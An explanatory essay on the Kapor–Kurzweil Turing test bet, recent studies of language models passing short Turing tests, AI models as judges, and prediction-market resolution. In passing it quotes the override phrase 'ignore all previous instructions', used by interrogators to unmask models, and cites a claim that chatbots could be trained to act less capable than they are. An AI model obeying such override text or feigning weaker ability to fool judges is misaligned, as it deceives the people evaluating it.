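Under the terms in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full set takes 24 hours. The judges must not know the people, even by reputation, and all the candidates may invent their life histories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

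- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

A computer that imitated humans perfectly could still fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, and each ranked them at random and called only the lowest one a machine, the computer would meet both conditions about 56% of the time. That is slightly more than half because ties count in its favor.

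The rules also require at least three such trials in a session, but they don't specify how many the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. Assuming the trials are independent, the perfect imitation has about a 92% chance of winning a session of three if it has to pass only one, 59% if it has to pass two, and 18% if it has to pass all three.

Kapor and Kurzweil each sit on a three-person committee or send someone in their place. These two members choose the third, or the foundation does if they can't agree. The committee selects the judges and the human candidates, writes their instructions, and decides how to prevent cheating and resolve its own deadlocks. If either bettor is unavailable, it can also change the general rules, but only to fix an inconsistency, an unfair or unworkable rule, or a departure from what Turing intended.

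Each man published an essay explaining why he expected to win. Under the terms of the bet, if either dies before 2029, the foundation will use his essay to find a substitute with similar views.

Kurzweil can call a session before the final one if he raises the money for it, and he wins the bet if a computer passes at any time before the deadline.

### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of it down. We know what things smell like and how it feels to be afraid, and we have bodies and emotions that shape how we think. A computer that had learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about the most distinctively human parts of life. Kapor also pointed to past overconfidence in AI, such as the 1980s boom in "expert systems", which turned out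 to work only in narrow fields.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that expert systems were a poor route to intelligence. He expected later machines to copy the methods of the human brain, including those behind emotion, and to learn by talking to people and watching them interact on the web. Whether such a machine would be conscious didn't matter for the bet, because the test measures only performance. He accepted that the computer would be at a disadvantage because defending an invented life is harder than describing a real one, so he thought it would need to be more intelligent than a person to pass.

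### A victory that Kurzweil turned down

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The organizers relied on Turing's prediction that after five minutes an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that the organizers mistook this prediction for a pass mark.

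People congratulated Kurzweil on winning, but he replied that the claim was premature. He objected to the five-minute chats and to the character, which he thought restricted the conversation. He also tried the program, asking how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. It answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the exact number. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reports that when the foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all".

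The detailed rules helped here, because they called for a two-hour interview and this was a five-minute chat. Kurzweil had also predicted years earlier that people would make premature claims for a while, and that by the time most people accepted one, a machine would long since have been good enough. If he is right, the date when people agree that a machine has passed will be a poor guide to when machines became able to pass.

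### Machines that beat people in short chats

Jones and Bergen (2026) later provided much stronger evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. They analyzed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

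Some AI models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others were told little more than that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. They later repeated the experiment on Prolific with 15-minute games. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human, so guessing would produce 50%.

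| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
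| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human when the model was given the persona, but it lost most of its games without it. Kurzweil's chances may therefore depend on who writes the computer's instructions as well as on which model it runs. The instructions to the human participants matter too, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether those participants would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

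The results count against Kapor's main argument. Questions about human experiences or the weather were among the least effective at identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate such writing. Kurzweil's account doesn't fit perfectly either, since these models learned largely from text and nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain to build them.

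### Why these results don't settle the bet

At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 176 messages. This would give the judge far more opportunity to return to earlier answers, look for contradictions, or teach the candidate a new game and see how it plays.

It isn't clear how much this would help. LLaMA-3.1 offers the cleanest comparison, because it had the same persona prompt and interrogators from the same website in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56% when the games became longer, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. Interrogators did better against LLaMA in longer games in the five-minute experiments, but the number of messages made no difference in the 15-minute experiment. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to tell real group discussions from AI-generated ones, also found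 no significant effect of length, although its participants couldn't ask questions.

Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo. Only one participant mistook the model for the human. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, because Turing had proposed that version as the comparison for the machine. Participants took more than five minutes in both kinds of game, and the researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that AI passed.

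Time limits are only one possible explanation, though. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and even GPT-4o was easy to identify in five minutes when it wasn't given a persona. Measuring how much the time limit matters would require testing one model with the same prompt for five minutes, 15 minutes and two hours.

The judges in the bet may also be more skilled than those in the experiments. The committee can choose people who know how language models fail, while Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had wanted non-experts. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that participants who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting them. Jones and Bergen's later experiments found no consistent effect of such knowledge. But neither study recruited a panel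 of experts, which Kapor will presumably want.

A skilled judge would probably not make small talk, which interrogators did in 61% of the later games. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions with messages such as "ignore all previous instructions", though they may have been better at the game in other ways. If these tricks work, the committee will have to decide whether to allow them, since Kurzweil could argue that they expose a quirk of the software and reveal little about its intelligence.

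Incentives also differ. The students took part for course credit and the Prolific participants for pay. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether rewards for accuracy would make interrogators more careful. A judge in a famous bet will want to avoid being fooled in public, and the bet's human candidates might also try harder than a student who has to complete eight rounds.

Wellyanto and colleagues built an AI system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of his messages, and asked his friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating him, and the judges chose the system seven times. Neither result differs significantly from guessing. With only 20 rounds, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about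 43% to 82%, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone well makes an imitation much easier to detect. The judges in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet won't have the advantage of knowing the person well.

Longer interviews and better judges should both help Kapor, but Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to find a stronger model than the ones in these experiments. Forecasters on Metaculus favored Kurzweil in late October 2025. Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85% with 525 forecasters. On a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was May 2029, which implies a chance only somewhat above one half by the end of that year. The second question had fewer forecasters and different rules, so the two forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, but they suggest that the choice of rules could matter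 as much as several years of progress.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to use more of them and take a majority vote. If each judge is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 72% of the time with three judges and 83% with nine.

A majority vote fails when most judges share the same mistaken belief, and adding more such judges makes the wrong verdict more likely. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona picked the real human only 27% of the time. The majority vote of three such judges would be right about 18% of the time, and that of nine judges only 7%.

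Interrogators' reasons suggest where such errors come from. They most often mentioned style, such as a typo that made someone seem human, and a model can be prompted to write casually. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. They were comparing each candidate with their ideas of a person and a machine, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does.

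Judges of fiction could make the same kind of mistake if they associate good writing with stylistic habits that a model can copy. They may also disagree with each other, as the general readers did in the comparison of literary passages described earlier. A bigger panel will help if they disagree because of random carelessness, but if their tastes differ, it will only measure the average taste more precisely, and the bettors will still have to decide whose taste counts.

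#### Clues that people miss

People may fail to distinguish AI writing from human writing because the two don't differ or because they miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They collected short answers from people and AI models to questions about stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. They then showed judges one human answer and one AI answer to the same story. Some judges had to identify the AI's answer, and others the human's. 3,824 people took part, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges.

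The researchers measured sensitivity on a scale where zero means guessing and a negative number means choosing the wrong answer more often than the right one.

| Judge | Answers compared | Asked which is AI | Asked which is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

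People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognize than GPT-4's. When they had to pick the human answer, they scored 0.27, which means they were right less than 60% of the time. GPT-5 was right more than 80% of the time on the same task. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typos could tell human answers from GPT-5's with about 92% accuracy, so people missed most of the available clues.

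People also did considerably better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human, although the two tasks are logically the same. Anyone who writes instructions for a judging panel could therefore easily change its accuracy through wording without meaning to.

These were short written answers, and a chatbot with a persona might hide its origin by adding typos and leaving out punctuation. Even so, the results suggest that one definition in the Kapor–Kurzweil rules is important. It requires the judges to be humans whose intelligence is not enhanced by a machine, and it specifically excludes the use of an external computer. The judges therefore can't ask an AI model for a second opinion, although that may be the best way to detect an AI.

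### AI models as resolvers

If AI models can judge text better than people can, they might also be able to resolve forecasts. They are cheap, don't get tired, and could read a hundred novels in the time a prize committee takes to read one. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has already used models to help grade her predictions.

a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter from an investment firm, proposes that the creator of a market choose a particular model, prompt and set of sources at the start and record the choice on a blockchain, where nobody can change it. Traders could inspect the arrangement before they bet. When the market closed, the model would read the sources and decide who gets paid. It would have no money at stake, unlike the token holders who vote on disputed results in some markets.

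The newsletter concedes that a model might misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently, but says that predictability matters more than perfection because traders can allow for the model's known tendencies. The price then reflects those tendencies as well as the chance of the event, and the newsletter criticizes unreliable human resolvers for the same problem. It gives no error rates and says that experiments on accuracy are still under way.

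Even a low error rate can make Yes answers unreliable when the events are unlikely. Suppose 5% of the achievements in a set of questions happen, and a resolver gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. It will resolve about as many questions to Yes by mistake as it does correctly, so half of its Yes answers will be wrong. Somebody should therefore check surprising verdicts by hand.

#### Bias towards length, position and its own writing

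GPT-4 scored −1.11 as a judge partly because it tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the AI's answer or the human's. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than the human ones, so it looked fairly competent at finding AI writing but did worse than chance at finding human writing. It also chose the first of the two answers too often. A bettor who tested GPT-4 only on finding AI writing would have missed the problem. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) tested models as judges of Turing test transcripts and also found that they could mistake GPT-4 for a person more readily than they recognized real people.

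GPT-5 largely avoided these errors in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but a judge that can recognize its own style may favor its own work even when the authors' names are removed from the manuscripts. Zhao and colleagues didn't test for this bias, since they never asked GPT-5 which answer was better. A bet on AI fiction that used GPT-5 as the judge would have to rule it out. Using a model from a different company might help, though models trained on similar text may have similar preferences.

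A losing bettor would also want to know why the model decided against him, but its explanation might not give the real reason. GPT-5's stated reasons only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People judged less accurately, but their explanations matched their choices more closely. An appeal based only on the model's written reasons could therefore miss the cause of an error.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) offers one way to check such judges in advance. It turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments into a fixed test for language models, so anyone can measure a new model against known answers. This works for judging who wrote a text, but there is no answer key for whether a novel is excellent. The best available check in that case is to compare the model's verdicts with those of readers both sides trust.

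#### Accepting claims without checking them

A resolver that searches the web can also be misled by its sources. In June 2014 it would have found a university announcement and news reports that a computer had passed the Turing test. A model told to answer Yes if a credible institution reported a pass might have answered Yes, even though both bettors thought the claim plainly failed. The prompt would be partly at fault, but a better one would have to specify the interview length, the number of judges and the other conditions, and the model would have to detect that the announcement didn't meet them.

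People with money at stake may plant false evidence. The a16z newsletter describes a prediction market about territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A model that relied on the same map would have made the same mistake. The newsletter recommends several independent sources, but they offer less protection when they all repeat one company's press release about its own AI.

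A public judge is also easy to practice against. If a model wrongly accepts 5% of mediocre manuscripts, and its errors are independent, someone who privately tests 50 such manuscripts has a 92% chance of finding at least one it will accept. The rules would need to limit the number of entries or keep the exact prompt secret, which would give up the transparency that made the arrangement attractive.

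Finally, the chosen model must still be available when the bet is due. Jones and Bergen couldn't use GPT-4.5 in their 15-minute experiment because OpenAI had already retired it, and recording a model's name on a blockchain doesn't keep it running for five years. The parties could choose a model that anyone can download and store, but by 2031 it would be an old model judging much newer ones. Bettors who had committed to GPT-4 in 2023 would have been stuck with a judge that preferred the longer answer and was already worse than ordinary people on Zhao and colleagues' task.

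## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Prediction markets and forecasting websites combine the views of dozens or thousands of people, whereas a private bet records the views of only two. Journalists often quote the combined forecast as if it were one expert's estimate. To interpret it, readers need to know how the site produced it and who will decide whether the event happened.

### Where the numbers come from

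On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade with real money, and the price reflects what buyers and sellers currently accept. Someone with $100,000 can therefore move the price much further than someone with $100.

Manifold's traders use play money. A formula adjusts the price after each trade, so people can trade even when nobody is waiting to take the other side. Anyone can create a market, and the creator normally resolves it.

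Forecasters on Metaculus state probabilities instead of trading. If a question is about a date, they spread their probability over a range of dates. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and it rewards accuracy with points.

| Platform | What people risk | Source of the number | Usual resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money | Trades | Token holders, if traders keep disputing the result |
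| Kalshi | Real money | Trades | The company |
| Manifold | Play money | Trades, through a pricing formula | The market's creator |
| Metaculus | Points and reputation | Median of stated probabilities | The site's staff, or a panel named in the question |

A probability of 60% means something slightly different on each site. Metaculus forecasters don't lock up money, so the cost of waiting for a payout, which distorts prices in long-dated markets, doesn't affect them. But they lose little by leaving an old forecast in place, whereas a trader who spots an outdated price can make money by correcting it.

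### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The best-known crowd forecast about AI dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted a question that about 1,800 people have now answered. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the system an AGI, without the word "weakly". It has to do four things:

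1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. These tests use sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a word refers to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
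4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game. The rule is meant to exclude four separate programs joined together.

#### Which criteria AI has met

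AI systems have reached the level of ability that the second and third criteria were meant to test. Language models scored above 90% on WinoGrande in the early 2020s. The SAT criterion corresponds to a score of about 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, other models solved five Olympiad problems.

The limit on training data is now the hardest part of the SAT criterion to meet. It made sense in 2020, when a developer might have trained a small model specifically on old exams. Companies now train models on much of the public web, which contains many SAT papers, so a model that can easily do well on the exam may still break the rule. A developer could comply by filtering out the papers, but would have little other reason to do so.

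The Turing test criterion in Metaculus's weakly general AI question refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The weakly general AI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test of the same type, but that type is open to interpretation. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The short chats in which students and paid volunteers mistook GPT-4.5 for a person may therefore not count.

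A model can also fail such a test by knowing more than a person would. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that a person would answer some questions with "no idea", where a chatbot gives an informative reply. According to the essay, developers could fairly easily make a chatbot act less capable through further training or a better prompt, but an unmodified chatbot would fail.

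*Montezuma's Revenge* is probably the criterion that developers have least reason to attempt, because a company that sells coding assistants gains almost nothing by showing that its model can learn a game from 1984. The game was a favorite challenge for AI researchers in the 2010s because players must explore for a long time before they score any points. A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), set a limit of 30 minutes and was still open in November 2025.

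A commenter on Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* raised the same problem about a different test. The delay could be long. If a system that could meet all four criteria existed today, and there was a 30% chance each year that somebody would run the tests and publish the results, it would take two years for the chance of a published result to pass 50%.

Under the rules, the question can also resolve without a public demonstration if a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date therefore depends partly on developers' willingness to make such a claim and on the judgment of these three people.

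#### How the median has moved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. Dated copies from Metaculus show the later forecasts. The last column gives the median for Metaculus's separate, stricter question about "general AI".

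| Date of copy | Median for weakly general AI | Months away | Median for the stricter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | not shown |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 |

The median forecast date moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, but forecasters may not have become more pessimistic about AI. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026. When it didn't, even a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have moved her median later, because she could rule out the earliest dates.

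Between June and October 2026, the medians for both questions moved much earlier, by more than two years for the stricter one. The two questions share few criteria, and news about Atari games, for example, would have affected only one of them, so forecasters had probably changed their minds about AI progress in general.

In the October copy from Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so on 26 October forecasters were giving a 25% chance to dates more than a month in the past. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have thought that an existing system would eventually qualify, because the rules date the event to the first public description of the system, even if the judges accept it later.

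A forecaster who is certain that nothing described before 23 September 2026 will qualify would remove that 25% and scale up the rest. Her new median would be the date by which the crowd gives a 62.5% chance, probably in 2028. That could be several months later than the crowd's median even if she agreed with the crowd about all future progress.

#### Why this is not a date for human-level AI

A system could meet the four criteria without being anything like human-level AI. A developer could train an existing model further on common-sense sentences, exam questions and a single video game. Because the same model would do all four tasks, it would arguably count as unified, even if the extra training had made it worse at everything else. A system that could do most office jobs, on the other hand, might not meet the criteria because it never plays *Montezuma's Revenge*.

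According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio, and to have general robotic capabilities, demonstrated by assembling a complicated model car. The system must also score highly on MMLU and APPS, two benchmarks from Barnett's list of milestones. Building a model car is better evidence of general ability than an Atari score, but a developer of office software has no more reason to demonstrate that its system can build model cars than that it can play Atari games.

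Headlines rarely make clear which question they refer to. The Decoder's "human-like AI by 2026" referred to the weaker question. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives a Metaculus median of 2033 for "AGI", which matches the stricter question. A reader who compared the two headlines might conclude that forecasters had pushed their estimate back seven years, when most of the difference comes from the criteria.

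Forecasts of the same question can also seem to disagree because they are summarized differently. Manifold copied the stricter criteria into its own market, *When will the first general AI system*, where the expected year in April 2026 was about 2036. Metaculus's median that spring was around 2033. Forecasters on both sites could have held the same beliefs, because an expected year is an average, and a small chance that AGI takes until 2100 raises an average much more than a median.

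Even the stricter question may not satisfy people who care about AGI in the ordinary sense. Traders in a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance of yes. The market's creator will decide the answer by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so the market relies on the kind of personal judgment that Metaculus's criteria were meant to avoid.

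### Markets on matters of taste

Manifold's flexible rules allow markets on tasks that Metaculus would probably reject as too hard to resolve. Scott Alexander created one of the best known, on whether AI will be able to generate a full, high-quality film from a prompt in early 2028. His example is a two-hour crossover between *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The result should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, although it only has to be "pretty good". The system doesn't have to be public, as long as somebody confirms that it exists.

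This wording avoids some of the failures described earlier, because it doesn't require a film to win a prize whose organizers may ban AI or a company to release its system. But "comparable to a big-budget studio film" could mean comparable to an acclaimed film or to an expensive flop. A system might produce two hours of beautiful images with a plot that stops making sense halfway through. A trader who correctly predicts what the system can do still has to guess how much a flaw like that will bother Alexander, and whether he will accept a film the company picked from fifty attempts.

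Forecasters can badly misjudge a resolver, as they did with Alexander's image bet. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) required a model to win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but Chen's raters didn't pass enough of DALL-E 3's pictures, and the question resolved No.

The forecast's Brier score was 0.81. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident, but their 90% forecast left little room for error about what the models could draw or how strictly Chen would judge the drawings. To reach 90%, forecasters who thought a model was 95% likely to draw the scenes well enough for most people also had to think Chen was about 95% likely to agree.

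Letting unnamed experts decide the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus criteria but would resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed that AI had met them. In March 2025 the price was 29%. One trader bought No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another wanted to bet but refused, because he thought industry experts were biased and the creator should define the event directly. When people stay out of a market for this reason, the price doesn't reflect what they know.

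#### Asking what a company will announce

Some questions are about what an AI's developer will claim, so that no one has to judge the AI itself. Metaculus had a question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Anyone could check the answer, which was No. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim during that year to have developed AGI.

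Such forecasts are about companies' incentives as well as their technology. A company might claim AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the word because it would alarm regulators. TechBullion reports that in January 2026 Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, while Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9%. The deadlines are three years apart, and only the Kalshi price is specifically about OpenAI. Even if the deadlines matched, a reader could not compare the two prices without knowing whether a company's announcement would be enough to settle each market.

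### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Once the result of a Polymarket contract seems clear, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal within a short period, the contract pays out based on that outcome. A challenger must also put up a deposit, and the first challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that too, the outcome is decided by a vote.

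The voters are people who hold the digital tokens of UMA, a separate service. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a case that went to a vote after two disputed proposals, with the vote expected to finish within 48 to 96 hours. Token holders argue about the evidence on the chat platform Discord. People with more tokens get more votes, and anyone who votes with the minority pays a penalty.

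The penalty for voting against the majority is meant to make voters look for the right answer, and it should work when the answer is obvious. If everyone can see who won an election, each voter votes for the truth because they expect the others to. But a voter who is right loses money when most of the others are wrong. If the question is whether an AI's novel is as good as a prizewinning one, no answer is obvious, and a cautious voter may copy whichever large token holder speaks first.

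Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which at least 60% of active UMA voters over the past year had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the contract they were helping to decide. No rule prevents this. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

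These figures show conflicts of interest, but not how often a conflict changed a result. A voter with a small stake and few tokens might have had no influence. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

One voter, known as Scout, openly defended betting on disputes while voting on them. He argued that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a case, while a trader has a reason to study it properly. But a trader who owns Yes contracts also has a reason to persuade others that the answer is Yes, whatever his research shows. A startup that votes on behalf of many token holders had dismissed Scout from its committee over allegations of past market manipulation, which he denied.

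Polymarket's main defense is that disputes are rare. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that only 0.2% of contracts go to a UMA vote. But the rate may be much higher for contracts that depend on judgment than for contracts on football scores. If 1% of contracts had seriously arguable wording and all the disputes came from those, one in five of the arguable contracts would go to a vote. Most contracts on whether an AI can write well or make a good film would be in that group.

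The number of disputes is also growing. The *Journal* reported in May 2026 that more than 1,150 Polymarket contracts had led to disputes since January, more than in all of 2025. Trading had also grown quickly, so the proportion of contracts disputed may not have risen.

Ordinary words cause much of the trouble in resolving contracts. One trader lost $567 because 87% of the votes supported the reading that a ceasefire between Israel and the Lebanese government covered Hezbollah. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a larger dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. The word looked clear until there was an agreement that could be read either way. "High-quality" and "without human help" could cause the same problem in a contract about AI.

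Polymarket resolved disputes itself until early 2022. It began using UMA, which relies on scattered token holders, when it settled with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) over alleged breaches of American rules. The change strengthened Polymarket's argument that it operated outside the United States. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

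Kalshi decides disputes itself, so responsibility for each decision is clear. Because it earns money from trading, it has a reputation to protect, but it also has to choose which of its customers will lose.

### Rules that change after trading starts

Both platforms sometimes issue "clarifications" of a contract's rules while people are trading it, and these can decide the outcome before any vote. A second *Journal* report, from June 2026 and republished by Mint, covers two of the most disputed clarifications.

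The first concerned Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any by May 31. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin the previous week. Trading was still open because of a dispute, and Hunter Guo, a student in London, bought Yes contracts. Polymarket then added a note that the news also had to be public by the deadline. Guo lost $35,000. 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on Yes.

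Guo's reading was natural, because the contract was about when Strategy sold bitcoin and the sale took place in May. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had refused late evidence in earlier cases, and that contracts might never settle if new information could always reopen them. They had a point about the precedents, but a newcomer who read only the contract could not have known about them, so his bet partly tested his knowledge of Polymarket's customs.

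An AI contract could easily run into this problem. Suppose a lab announces on 20 December that its model has written an outstanding novel, and a panel of critics confirms this in February. A contract that expires on 31 December and requires confirmation by then would resolve No. Under the rules for Metaculus's weakly general AI question, the February confirmation would count, and the resolution date would be 20 December.

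In the second case, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, traders on Kalshi could bet on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on June 1. Most of them favored Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. Rodríguez contracts crashed after Kalshi announced on April 15 that Maduro would be the winner if the contract expired that day. Kalshi's reason was that Venezuelan state institutions still recognized Maduro, who was in jail in New York, as the constitutional president.

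A month earlier, a trader had written on Kalshi's Discord forum that he thought he had found a serious mispricing, and the next day he pointed out the ambiguity to a staff member. Kalshi said that traders can't profit by asking for a clarification because they can't predict how it will turn out. That seems too strong, since a trader who has read the rules more carefully than other traders may have a good idea of the answer, and a clarification would let him collect his profit without waiting for the event.

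Before April 15, the price of a Rodríguez contract combined two forecasts, one about Venezuelan politics and one about how Kalshi would interpret "officially". Someone using the price only to forecast who would govern the country would have been right to ignore the crash. The same would apply to a contract on the best AI model if a leaderboard changed its scoring method and the platform had to announce which version counted. The price might jump from 20% to 80% without any change in the models.

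Refusing to clarify isn't obviously fairer, since traders would then keep buying contracts that the platform knew were unclear. Christiano faced this choice when he posted detailed rules for the Olympiad market shortly before the 2025 contest. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander complains that markets offer only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people constantly game the resolution criteria. Regulation may narrow the range of questions further. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract. Under such rules, a platform could more safely list a contract on an AI's benchmark score than one on whether an AI can write a good novel.

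### Trading by people inside AI companies

In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relies on reporting by *WIRED*, describes wider signs of insider trading. Polymarket's trades are public, but traders use pseudonyms. The data firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions on events related to OpenAI, spread across 60 wallets. In the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000.

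New wallets that make large, well-timed bets are suspicious, but a careful outsider might also open a new wallet after finding a public clue. Investigators need more than the pattern of trades to prove that someone used confidential information.

According to AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026), prosecutors allege that the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo used unpublished data to bet on which people would top the company's 2025 search rankings. These contracts weren't about AI models, but an employee who had seen unpublished test results could exploit a contract on a model's benchmark score in the same way. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo has asked the court to dismiss the charges. Polymarket now bans trading by people who may hold confidential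 information about an event or who could influence it.

Some people defend insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. If employees know that their company will launch a browser tomorrow, their bets pass some of that knowledge on to everyone who watches the price. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) gives an alarming version of the same point, since the trades can only reveal secrets if they carry real information. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, makes a different argument, that transparent trading helps to expose insiders, as reported in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026).

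The gain in accuracy may come too late to be useful. A price that becomes accurate a few hours before a launch hardly helps someone who wanted to plan for it six months earlier.

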